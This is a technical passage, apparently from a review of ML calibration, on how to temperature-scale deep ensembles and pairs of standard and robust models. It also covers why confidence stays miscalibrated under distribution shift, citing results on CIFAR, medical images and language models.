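| ID-calibrated ensemble | Held-out labelled ID examples | None, only two temperatures to fit | 2 |
| Tuned ensemble | Held-out labelled ID examples | None, only eleven weights to compare | 2, or 1 if one model gets all the weight |
| WiSE-FT | A shared architecture and starting point, and a mixing weight | None | 1 |
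| BANG | The same as WiSE-FT, plus the labelled training data | Fine-tuning again with label smoothing or Mixup | 1 |
| In-N-Out self-training | The labelled training data and many unlabelled ID inputs | Training on the new labels | 1 |

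## Ensembles of similar models: calibrate the members or the average

Most ensembles of neural networks combine similar models rather than a standard model and a robust one. Developers usually train the same network several times on the same data and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The resulting group of models is called a deep ensemble.

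The members of a deep ensemble tend to be miscalibrated to about the same degree, so their fitted temperatures should be nearly equal, and most of the accuracy gain from calibrating them disappears. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, report 78.4% accuracy for an ensemble on CIFAR-100 whether or not they calibrated its members first. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, tested four kinds of network on the same dataset and found that fitting a temperature for each member never changed the ensemble's accuracy by more than 0.04 points.

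What remains is the problem of getting good probabilities from the ensemble, and for that purpose calibrating the members can do harm.

### Why an average of calibrated models is underconfident

Let $p_m(k)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, and let $\hat{y}$ be the class that the ensemble predicts. The ensemble's confidence is the average of the members' probabilities for $\hat{y}$. No member gives $\hat{y}$ more probability than it gives its own top class, so

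$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(\hat{y}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_m(k)$$

This holds on every input, so it also holds on average. The ensemble's average confidence can't exceed the mean of its members' average confidences.

Suppose two members are each right on 90% of inputs and have an average confidence of 0.90. If their ensemble is right on 93%, its average confidence is still at most 0.90, which is at least 3 points below its accuracy.

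Disagreement between members makes the gap larger. With two classes and two members, if the members predict different classes for an input, the ensemble's confidence is lower than their mean confidence by $q - 0.5$, where $q$ is the confidence of the less confident member. If the members disagree on 10% of inputs and $q$ averages 0.7 on those inputs, the ensemble's average confidence falls by another 0.02, to 0.88.

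An average can be too low even when the members agree. If two calibrated members both give class A a probability of 0.8, the average is 0.8. But if the classes are equally common and the members are independent given the label, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Copies of one network rely on much of the same evidence, so the true probability is probably well below 0.94, but averaging doesn't raise the probability when members agree.

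Ensembles nevertheless have a reputation for improving calibration. Single networks are usually overconfident, and averaging them lowers confidence while raising accuracy, which brings the two closer together. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment, single networks had an ECE of 9.8% and the plain ensemble had an ECE of 5.9%. This improvement depends on the members being overconfident.

### Earlier results on averaged forecasts

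Statisticians had found the same problem with probability forecasts. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless one forecast gets all the weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1. They therefore recommend recalibrating the average even when every forecast is calibrated, and propose fitting a nonlinear correction to do so.

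A short calculation by Rahaman and Thiery shows why this happens with two classes. Let $p$ be a model's probability for class A, let $y$ be 1 if the true class is A and 0 otherwise, and define

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

The term $(y-p)^2$ is the squared error the model actually makes, and $p(1-p)$ is the squared error to expect if its probability is right. $D$ is zero for a calibrated model and negative for one that is underconfident overall. For two members with equal weight,

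$$D\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) = \frac{D(p_1)+D(p_2)}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(p_1-p_2)^2\right]$$

If both members are calibrated, only the last term is left, and it makes $D$ negative whenever the members' probabilities differ. The more they differ, the more underconfident the average becomes. But an ensemble of equally good models can be more accurate than its members only if their probabilities differ.

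### Two propositions and two senses of calibration

Wu and Gales prove two results that seem to conflict until one looks at what each means by calibration.

Proposition 1 uses the weakest sense of calibration, in which average confidence equals accuracy. They call this global top-label calibration, although it doesn't require confidence and accuracy to match within each predicted class. If all the members and the ensemble are calibrated in this sense, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. The proof replaces each average confidence in the inequality above with the accuracy it equals.

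Proposition 2 assumes that each member's average probability for every class equals the share of inputs that belong to that class, a property Wu and Gales call global all-label calibration. The ensemble then has the same property, because its average probability for a class is the mean of the members' averages, which are all equal to that share.

A model can meet the condition on class frequencies and still have the wrong confidence. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and an ensemble predicts each of them half the time with a confidence of 0.85. Its average probability for A is 0.5, which matches A's frequency. But if its predictions are right 93% of the time, its confidence is 8 percentage points too low.

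Neither proposition determines what happens at each confidence level. Wu and Gales can extend the accuracy bound to individual levels only when the members are calibrated on the same groups of inputs, and they say a final theoretical answer is still missing.

### Three places to put a temperature

A developer can rescale a deep ensemble in three ways. The names below are used throughout this section.

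**Separate temperatures.** The developer fits $T_m$ to member $m$ alone and then averages:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_m}{T_m}\right)$$

**A shared temperature.** All members use the same $T$, which the developer chooses to make the average well calibrated:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_m}{T}\right)$$

**A final temperature.** The developer averages the original probabilities to get $\bar{p}$ and rescales the result:

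$$\frac{\bar{p}_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar{p}_j^{\,1/T}}$$

Only a temperature applied after averaging is certain to leave the ensemble's predicted classes unchanged, because raising probabilities to a positive power keeps their order. Giving each member its own temperature can change the predicted classes by changing how much each member influences the average.

A shared temperature can also change the ensemble's predicted class, except with two equally weighted members and two classes. Suppose three equally weighted members choose between classes A and B, and their logit gaps are 5, −1 and −1, with positive values favouring A. At a temperature of 1, the average probability of A is 0.51, so the ensemble predicts A. At 0.5, the average is 0.41, so the ensemble predicts B. Lower temperatures bring each member's probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so the average becomes more like a majority vote.

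A shared temperature usually leaves the members somewhat overconfident, which offsets the confidence lost in averaging. If a final temperature is applied to the average instead, it is usually below 1 because it has to raise the confidence. In the two-class example above, a temperature of about 0.77 would raise a confidence of 0.88 to 0.93.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Rahaman and Thiery proposed the final temperature for deep ensembles under the name "pool-then-calibrate", and knew of no earlier study of it. These are their results with the full CIFAR-100 training set:

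| Procedure | Ensemble accuracy | Ensemble ECE | Ensemble NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Separate temperatures | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Final temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Separate temperatures cut the members' own ECE from 9.8% to 2.1% but more than doubled the ensemble's ECE, to 13.2%. Most of that 13.2% can be traced to the gain in accuracy. The ensemble was 7.6 points more accurate than its members, which were 70.8% accurate, and its confidence could not reflect that gain. The other 5.6 points or so must come mainly from disagreement between members.

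Averaging harms calibration even more when the members are already underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with Mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ECE was 7.3% for one network and 13.9% for an ensemble of 15, and applying a temperature after averaging reduced the ensemble's ECE to 3.2%. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* reports that ensembling also compounds the underconfidence caused by training methods that soften the labels. BANG uses such methods too, but it averages parameters rather than predictions, so these results don't apply to it directly.

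Wu and Gales built ensembles of ten networks for each of four designs, from LeNet, a small and old one, to the much larger Wide ResNet. They chose temperatures to minimise ECE on 5,000 held-out images:

| Network | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, no rescaling | ECE, a temperature per member | ECE, final temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
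| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Giving each member its own temperature looks far better here than in the other experiment, but these members can't have been calibrated individually. The LeNet ensemble was 7 points more accurate than a single LeNet, so its ECE would have been at least 7% if the members' confidence had matched their accuracy. Its ECE was 3.2%, so the members were still overconfident. Wu and Gales apparently chose the temperatures to suit the ensemble. When they calibrated each member individually, the ensemble was underconfident for every design they plotted.

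They also combined the designs, which comes closer to pairing a standard model with a robust one. Each group of ten networks counted as one member with equal weight. Wu and Gales could calibrate each group with its own temperature, rescale the overall average, or do both:

| Combined groups | Temperatures | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without LeNet | None | 83.54% | 3.3% | 0.585 |
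| Without LeNet | Each group | 83.57% | 1.9% | 0.578 |
| Without LeNet | Overall average | 83.54% | 1.3% | 0.577 |
| Without LeNet | Both | 83.57% | 1.2% | 0.578 |
| With LeNet | None | 83.34% | 15.5% | 0.724 |
| With LeNet | Each group | 83.25% | 12.2% | 0.695 |
| With LeNet | Overall average | 83.34% | 2.0% | 0.604 |
| With LeNet | Both | 83.25% | 2.2% | 0.626 |

The combination's higher accuracy explains the 12.2%. The four groups have a mean accuracy of 74.2% and the combination has 83.25%, so even if each group were perfectly calibrated, their average would be at least 9 points underconfident.

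Rescaling the overall average produced nearly all the improvement in the probabilities on these ID images. Calibrating the groups first made little difference without LeNet and was slightly harmful with it. The LeNet group was underconfident, so calibration raised its confidence and gave a much weaker model more influence. Accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, or nine of the 10,000 test images, but the NLL also got worse. Calibrating members first therefore needs some justification other than better ID probabilities.

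### Separate against shared temperatures on four tasks

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, by Fredsgaard and Schmidt, extends the comparison beyond images. The four tasks are:

- CIFAR-10 images, with four Wide ResNets.
- NCI1, a two-class task on chemical compounds represented as graphs, with four graph networks.
- Covertype, which asks for the type of forest from map data, with eight simple feed-forward networks.
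- AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, with eight recurrent networks.

They fitted temperatures by minimising NLL on held-out data, either for each member or for the ensemble as a whole. These are the averages over five or ten runs, with 5% of the training data held out:

| Task | NLL, no rescaling | NLL, separate | NLL, shared | ECE, no rescaling | ECE, separate | ECE, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
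| CIFAR-10 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| NCI1 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.443 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Covertype | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| AG News | 0.235 | 0.242 | 0.234 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The ensembles' error rates barely changed. The largest change was on NCI1, from 19.22% to 19.18% with a shared temperature, well within the reported margin of error.

Calibrating the members can hurt the ensemble's calibration, most clearly on AG News. Separate temperatures there lowered the members' ECE from 3.8% to 1.6% but raised the ensemble's from 2.1% to 4.2%. On CIFAR-10, a shared temperature had the opposite effect, raising the members' ECE from 1.2% to 1.7% and lowering the ensemble's from 0.9% to 0.5%.

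Fredsgaard and Schmidt conclude that developers should always fit the temperature to the ensemble and avoid calibrating members individually. Their results support a shared temperature over separate ones, since it did as well or better on all four tasks, but the results are weaker evidence that a deep ensemble needs rescaling at all. The shared temperature clearly improved the ECE on CIFAR-10, made almost no difference on Covertype and AG News, and worsened it on NCI1. On NCI1, 5% of the training data is only about 164 compounds, so an accuracy measured on them has a standard error of 3 points, as large as the calibration error that the temperature is supposed to correct.

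With even less data, fitting the temperatures can fail. When they held out 1% of the NCI1 training data, about 33 compounds, separate temperatures raised the ensemble's average error from 19.2% to 31.3%. The members' average error also rose, from 20.3% to 31.9%. A positive temperature can't cause this because it preserves the order of the classes, so in some runs the search probably returned a negative temperature, which reverses that order. A bisection search over positive values prevents this.

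Fredsgaard and Schmidt also compared a temperature shared by all members with one applied to the average, in a single run per task. NLL and ECE were nearly identical, and so were the best temperatures. Rahaman and Thiery had found that the two performed about equally well. Scaling the average is therefore the simpler choice, since it can't change the predicted classes.

Like temperature, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) can suit the members and not the ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tuned this setting, and on three of the four tasks the ensemble did best with a lighter penalty than a single network did. The lighter penalty reduced the error from 19.2% to 18.5% on NCI1 and from 3.31% to 3.16% on Covertype, but it also raised the ECE on Covertype from 0.1% to 0.4%.

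Early stopping, which ends training once the loss on held-out data stops improving, gave the clearest benefit when it was based on the ensemble's loss instead of each member's. Training ran longer, and error and NLL were lower on all four tasks. Adding a shared temperature afterward brought no consistent improvement.

### Calibrate unlike models first, then the average

The advice not to calibrate members is compatible with the case for ID-calibrated ensembles because the two have different purposes. When the members are a standard and a robust model, separate temperatures correct their relative influence, which neither a shared temperature nor one applied to the average can do. On Waterbirds, which has two classes, an ensemble with one shared temperature would make the same predictions as the plain ensemble, so its worst-group accuracy would be 66.9%, compared with 81.1% with separate temperatures.

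ID-calibrated ensembles are still underconfident. Outside Africa, the calibrated land-cover models have a mean confidence of 73.9%, but their ensemble is 77.2% accurate, so its confidence is at least 3.3 points too low. Over the nine natural ID datasets, the two models' mean accuracy is about 87.8% and the ensemble's is 90.3%. If each model's confidence matches its accuracy, the ensemble's confidence is too low by at least 2.5 points on average.

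A developer can correct this in a second stage:

1. Fit $T_{\text{std}}$ and $T_{\text{rob}}$ separately on held-out ID data and average the rescaled probabilities, as before. This fixes the ensemble's predictions.
2. Measure the ensemble's accuracy on held-out ID data and find the final temperature at which its average confidence equals that accuracy. Then rescale the averaged probabilities with the formula for a final temperature given above.

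The second stage can't undo any accuracy gained in the first, on ID or shifted data, because it leaves every predicted class unchanged. In the closest test, Wu and Gales used different network designs and added a final temperature after calibrating the groups. This reduced the ECE from 1.9% to 1.2% without LeNet and from 12.2% to 2.2% with it. These results are for ID data, and confidence on shifted data is a separate problem.

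If only the predicted class matters, the developer can skip the second stage. It is worth doing when the probabilities guide decisions. For instance, if a system sends every prediction with a confidence below 0.9 to a human reviewer, an underconfident ensemble would cause it to send too many.

The developer can use the same held-out examples for both stages, since they fit only three numbers. But 500 examples may be too few when the correction is small. On land cover, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, while the gap is at least 3.3 points.

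## Why confidence stays wrong under shift after calibration

Fitting a final temperature corrects an ensemble's confidence only on in-distribution data. On shifted data, a model can choose the right class more often and still give it the wrong probability. Calibrating before ensembling mainly improves accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues measured each model's ECE on both kinds of data. They report the averages after calibration, and the averages before it follow from their per-dataset figures:

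| Model | ID, before | ID, after | Shifted, before | Shifted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.0% | 1.6% | 18.0% | 11.3% |
| Robust | 4.7% | 2.3% | 7.8% | 6.8% |

Calibrating on ID data cut the standard model's calibration error on shifted data by more than a third, but left it seven times as high as on ID data. The robust model's calibration error under shift changed little. Most of the remaining error was overconfidence. The standard model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy on 13 of the 14 shifted test sets, and the robust model's was higher on 12.

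Making an ensemble more accurate can conflict with keeping its individual models well calibrated. On DomainNet, calibration made the ensemble much more accurate on the photographs, partly by raising the robust model's confidence. But the same adjustment increased that model's ECE on those photographs from 1.8% to 5.5%.

### How accuracy can improve when both confidences are wrong

As shown earlier, an ensemble's choice between two classes depends on how the models' confidences compare, so a confidence error common to both can cancel. On Entity-30's new subcategories, the standard model has an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 60.7%, and the robust model has 77.5% and 63.2%. Both are overconfident by nearly the same amount, about 15 points, and the ensemble's accuracy is 64.7%, higher than either model's.

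The error still matters to anyone who uses the probabilities. In the earlier example, the system sends predictions with confidence below 0.9 to a human reviewer, so the developer expects at most 10% of the remaining predictions to be wrong. If a shift makes 25% of those predictions wrong, the system will still accept them.

### Why one temperature can't suit both kinds of data

Suppose a two-class model has a logit gap of 4 on every input, but is right on 90% of ID inputs and only 70% of shifted ones. A temperature gives all these inputs the same confidence:

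| Data used to choose $T$ | $T$ | Confidence | Error on ID data | Error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 1.82 | 0.90 | none | 20 points too high |
| Shifted | 4.72 | 0.70 | 20 points too low | none |
| Equal mix of both | 2.89 | 0.80 | 10 points too low | 10 points too high |

Logit gaps usually shrink somewhat under shift, which lowers confidence even at a fixed temperature. But the ID temperature would calibrate the shifted data too only if the gap there shrank from 4 to about 1.5. If it shrank to 3, confidence would be 0.84, still 14 points too high.

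When a model is underconfident on ID data, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence everywhere, including on shifted inputs that the model gets wrong. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports this for chest X-ray classifiers, using temperatures fitted on one dataset, CheXpert, and applied to another, MIMIC-CXR. The effect on ECE was mixed, but average confidence on incorrect predictions rose in all four cases tested.

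### How far confidence lags behind accuracy

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large study of this problem. It compared temperature scaling with several other methods on images, text and online advertising data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the test images were distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on the original images and under mild distortion, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion increased. Deep ensembles of ten networks did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't produce a similar improvement, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from having more parameters.

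In the advertising task, temperature scaling made the model's probabilities worse under shift. The model predicted whether a user would click on an advertisement, and Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing some of its categorical inputs with random values. Under this shift, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, was higher (worse) with temperature scaling than without it. The predicted classes did not change.

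Artificial distortions may actually understate the problem, because a network's confidence responds to them more than to some natural shifts. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks on some subtypes of each class and tested them on others, as in Living-17. These are their results on that dataset for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch:

| Test images | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, vector scaling |
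|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen subtypes | 89.2% | 93.4% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Unseen subtypes | 56.8% | 84.4% | 27.6% | 19.6% | 25.3% |

On the unseen subtypes, accuracy fell by 32 points and confidence by 9. When Su and colleagues distorted images of the seen subtypes until accuracy fell by the same amount, confidence fell by 19 points. Pictures of unfamiliar species are as sharp as pictures of familiar ones, so little about them lowers the network's confidence. Vector scaling, which has more parameters to fit, transferred to the unseen subtypes even less well than temperature scaling.

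A temperature fitted on the unseen subtypes would correct most of the error, but the developer would need to know which inputs to apply it to. Low confidence does not identify those inputs well. On the three larger datasets in the study, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of images from seen subtypes flagged only 12% to 16% of images from unseen subtypes.

Confidence also became worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. On most of the datasets, the chance that a correct prediction had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell by 15 to 18 percentage points. A single temperature can't fix this, because it hardly changes the order of the confidences, and with two classes it doesn't change the order at all.

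More varied training data seems to help. When Su and colleagues increased the number of subtypes from one to four, keeping the number of training images per class fixed, the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes fell from 31 to 23 points.

Under some shifts, ID calibration has almost no effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, fitted a temperature on clear images and tested it on images with simulated cloud. For one model at medium cloud severity, ECE was 40.0% before scaling and 40.3% after.

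### Adding unrelated images to the calibration data

The broadest comparison of remedies under natural shifts is by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four are Living-17, Entity-30, iWildCam and a version of DomainNet with photographs as the ID data. The other four are medical:

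- Rating breast density in mammograms, with images from other scanners as the shifted data.
- Detecting disease in chest X-rays, with CheXpert as the ID data and MIMIC-CXR as the shifted data.
- Grading diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from different countries and cameras.
- Detecting cancer in tissue slides that other hospitals had stained differently (Camelyon17).

Roschewitz and colleagues compared four main ways to calibrate a trained model: temperature scaling, isotonic regression (which fits a flexible, never-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy), a hybrid of the two, and energy-based calibration. Energy-based calibration normally uses some images unrelated to the task, so they tested every method with and without such images to make the comparison fair.

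The unrelated images were photographs of textures, and the researchers used the same collection for every task, including the medical ones. They added about one texture for every ten ID examples, gave it a target that assigned equal probability to every class, and fitted the calibrator on the combined data. For single models, this lowered calibration error under shift on all eight tasks, a statistically significant improvement. When every calibration method used the extra images, the researchers found no significant differences between them. Plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based calibration, so the advantage seems to come from the images rather than the energy formula.

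The two-class example shows how this works and what it costs. Add 100 unrelated images to 1,000 ID examples, and suppose the model has a logit gap of 4 on these too. The target for each unrelated image is 0.5, so the average target for the predicted class falls from 0.90 to

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.5}{1100} = 0.864$$

Minimising log loss now gives a temperature of 2.17 and a confidence of 0.864 on every input. Confidence on shifted data is now 16 points too high instead of 20, but confidence on ID data, which was correct before, is almost 4 points too low. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off on five of the eight tasks. The textures contain no information about the actual shift. They lower confidence everywhere by an amount that depends on how many the developer adds.

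Changing the training method can also reduce overconfidence. The best method combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards less confident predictions. Without later calibration, this combination halved the ECE under shift on Living-17 and Entity-30. But after calibration, no training method consistently did better than ordinary training.

Starting from a foundation model made a larger difference. Models fine-tuned from networks such as CLIP were substantially better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of calibrator. Model size doesn't explain this, because larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. Su and colleagues also found that pretraining helped but didn't remove the problem. On their largest dataset, it reduced the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes from 19.2 to 12.8 points.

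### Setting a different temperature for each input

If shifted inputs look different to the network, a calibrator could give them a higher temperature and leave ordinary inputs alone. Energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024, tries to do this with the energy of the logits:

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Energy contains information that the softmax discards. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5, but their energies are −2.4 and −7.4. As Roschewitz and colleagues describe the method, it has four steps:

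1. Fit an ordinary temperature $T_0$ on ID data.
2. Fit a bell curve $P_1$ to the energies of correctly classified ID examples.
3. Fit another bell curve $P_2$ to the energies of misclassified ID examples and unrelated images.
4. Give each input the temperature

$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z))$$

The numbers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are chosen to minimise the squared error of the resulting probabilities. When both are positive, inputs whose energy is typical of correct predictions get a lower temperature, and therefore higher confidence, while inputs whose energy is typical of mistakes get a higher temperature.

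Density-aware calibration (Tomani and colleagues, 2023) compares the network's internal features at several layers for a new input with those of its nearest neighbours in known data, and raises the temperature when the neighbours are far away. It can be added to most other calibrators. In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, adding it helped a lot on mammograms, had little effect on Living-17, Entity-30 and chest X-rays, and made some calibrators worse on tissue slides.

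Su and colleagues measured how far each image's features were from the average features of the nearest training class, and their results suggest a reason for the weak effect on Living-17. For networks trained from scratch, unseen subtypes were slightly closer than seen ones, so a temperature based on distance would not have lowered confidence more on the unseen ones. Pretraining made unseen subtypes easier to distinguish from seen ones, which could make density-aware methods more useful for fine-tuned models.

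Newer methods extend the same idea. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to 3D object detection, setting each temperature by how typical a candidate object is under a separate density model. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the rank of an input's confidence instead of its value. Ranks stay the same if a shift makes all the logits larger or smaller together, and the paper reports lower calibration error under severe shifts. Ranks help less when confidence no longer separates right predictions from wrong ones, as happened on unseen subtypes.

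All of these methods leave a single model's predicted class unchanged, but they could change an ensemble's. If a standard model's temperature rose on unfamiliar inputs, it would have less influence on the ensemble's predictions for those inputs. That might help when a shift weakens the standard model's evidence more than the robust model's, but Roschewitz and colleagues didn't test pairs of standard and robust models.

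### Calibrating ensembles before or after averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three models chosen at random from those they had trained. With every calibration method, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members. Fitting temperatures to the members before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than fitting one temperature after averaging, but a higher ECE on ID data for five of the eight tasks.

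This follows if two errors partly cancel. An average of calibrated models is underconfident on ID data, and a shift then lowers accuracy more than confidence. Take the earlier ensemble with a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 93% on ID data, and suppose that a shift changes these to 0.83 and 80%:

| Temperature | ID confidence | ID accuracy | Shifted confidence | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
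| Members only | 0.88 | 93% | 0.83 | 80% |
| Members, then a final temperature of 0.77 | 0.93 | 93% | 0.89 | 80% |

The final temperature removes a 5-point error on ID data and increases the error on shifted data from 3 points to 9.

Unrelated texture images helped single models but often made ensembles worse on both ID and shifted data. This may be because averaging already lowers the ensemble's confidence and the images lower it further. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary temperature scaling for each member, without unrelated images.

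Whether a final temperature would do harm under shift depends on the pair of models. Kumar and colleagues don't report the ensemble's confidence, but it can't on average exceed the mean of its members' confidences. Kumar and colleagues' per-dataset figures give these limits for the ID-calibrated ensemble:

| Shifted data | Highest possible average confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
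| Entity-30 | 76.8% | 64.7% | 12.1 |
| CelebA | 87.8% | 77.6% | 10.2 |
| Land cover | 69.0% | 60.8% | 8.2 |
| Living-17 | 90.0% | 82.2% | 7.8 |
| STL | 90.6% | 87.3% | 3.3 |
| Cropland | 93.5% | 91.3% | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 51.9% | 52.3% | −0.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.9% | 73.2% | −3.3 |
| iWildCam | 62.1% | 66.3% | −4.2 |
| DomainNet | 80.8% | 86.1% | −5.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.9% | 77.9% | −12.0 |

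The ensemble must be underconfident on the last five even under shift, by at least 12 points on ImageNet-R. A final temperature below 1 would probably improve its probabilities there. The ensemble may be overconfident on the first six, where raising its confidence could make its probabilities worse. The developer can't tell these cases apart without labels from the shifted data. A final temperature therefore makes sense if most inputs will be ID, but it is riskier if the probabilities matter most on shifted inputs.

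### Calibration across several training domains

When the ID data come from several sources, a developer can require calibration on each source separately, which is stricter than requiring it on the pooled data. In the synthetic data of Eastwood and colleagues, described earlier, the unstable feature matches the label 95% of the time in one training domain and 70% in the other. If the domains are equally large, a model that used only this feature would have a confidence of 0.825 and be perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, but it would be 12.5 points underconfident in the first domain and 12.5 points overconfident in the second. The stable feature matches the label 75% of the time in both domains, so a confidence of 0.75 is correct in both. Requiring calibration in each domain therefore rules out the unstable feature and keeps the stable one.

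Wald and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this for linear models. According to Kumar and colleagues, the result shows that a model calibrated on more training domains than there are features is also calibrated on new domains. With fewer domains, a model might balance several unstable features so that their errors happen to cancel in every training domain but not in a new one.

This condition is hard for a neural network to meet. The last layer of a ResNet-50 uses 2,048 features, while the iWildCam training data come from a little over 200 cameras. The developer also needs to know each example's domain and have enough labels to check calibration in every domain. An ID-calibrated ensemble needs data from only one domain, but its probabilities aren't guaranteed to be right in others.

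Another approach reweights the calibration data so that ID examples resembling the shifted inputs count for more. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, this requires that the probability of each label given the input stay the same and that the ID data include every kind of input that occurs after the shift. Living-17 fails the second requirement because its ID data has black bears and sloth bears but not the polar bears that appear after the shift, and reweighting can't add them.

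### Language models

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on shifted data. Temperature scaling only partly reduced the model's overconfidence, and its most confident answers were still right less often than their confidence implied. The paper proposes a competing training method, so its comparison of that method with temperature scaling needs independent confirmation, but the remaining overconfidence is consistent with the results for images.

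Low calibration error on ID data is also a poor predictor of which method will work on other data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted calibrators on one set of maths problems and tested them on another. One version of its method had low ID error but did worse on the second set than the model's uncalibrated token probabilities. A version that learned more of the procedure from data transferred better.

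Training can improve calibration even on data unlike the training set. *CALIBER* (2026) trains language models on maths problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Calibration also improved on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The paper treats a third test, SimpleQA, separately as a more extreme shift.

### When people disagree about the label

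Calibration can also be misleading without any shift if there is no single right label. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a comment toxic. If the dataset records only the majority vote, the comment is labeled toxic, and a model's confidence of 0.95 in that label is close to the recorded answer but far from the 60% of people who chose it. Fitting a temperature to majority votes can't correct this.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tried to measure the effect with two datasets that record many people's answers to each item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and ChaosNLI has 100 judgments on the logical relation between each pair of sentences. Dogah fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the full spread of human answers, then used the Brier score to compare both against that spread. The temperature fitted to majority labels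 did worse in all nine cases, by 0.002 to 0.003 on images and by 0.045 to 0.134 on text.

This is weak evidence for a large effect. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses fairly small models. Dogah chose the second temperature to minimise the same score he then used to judge it, so it was almost certain to score better than the first, even though he judged it on different examples. He also reports that the problem grows with model size. But on the text data that support this claim, accuracy fell from 75% for the smallest model to 53% for the largest, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of poor performance.

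Ordinary distribution shift probably also contributes to the large effect on text, because ChaosNLI examples are unusually ambiguous and the first temperature was fitted to ordinary validation data. That temperature left an ECE of 9% to 24% on text even against majority labels. In five of the six text cases, the temperature fitted to human answers also gave a lower ECE against majority labels, which disagreement alone wouldn't explain. The image results are a cleaner test of the effect of disagreement, which was small there.

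The distinction still matters for tasks like CivilComments. A moderation team that wants to know how many readers would find a comment toxic needs several people's judgments on each calibration example, because a majority label doesn't show how close the vote was.
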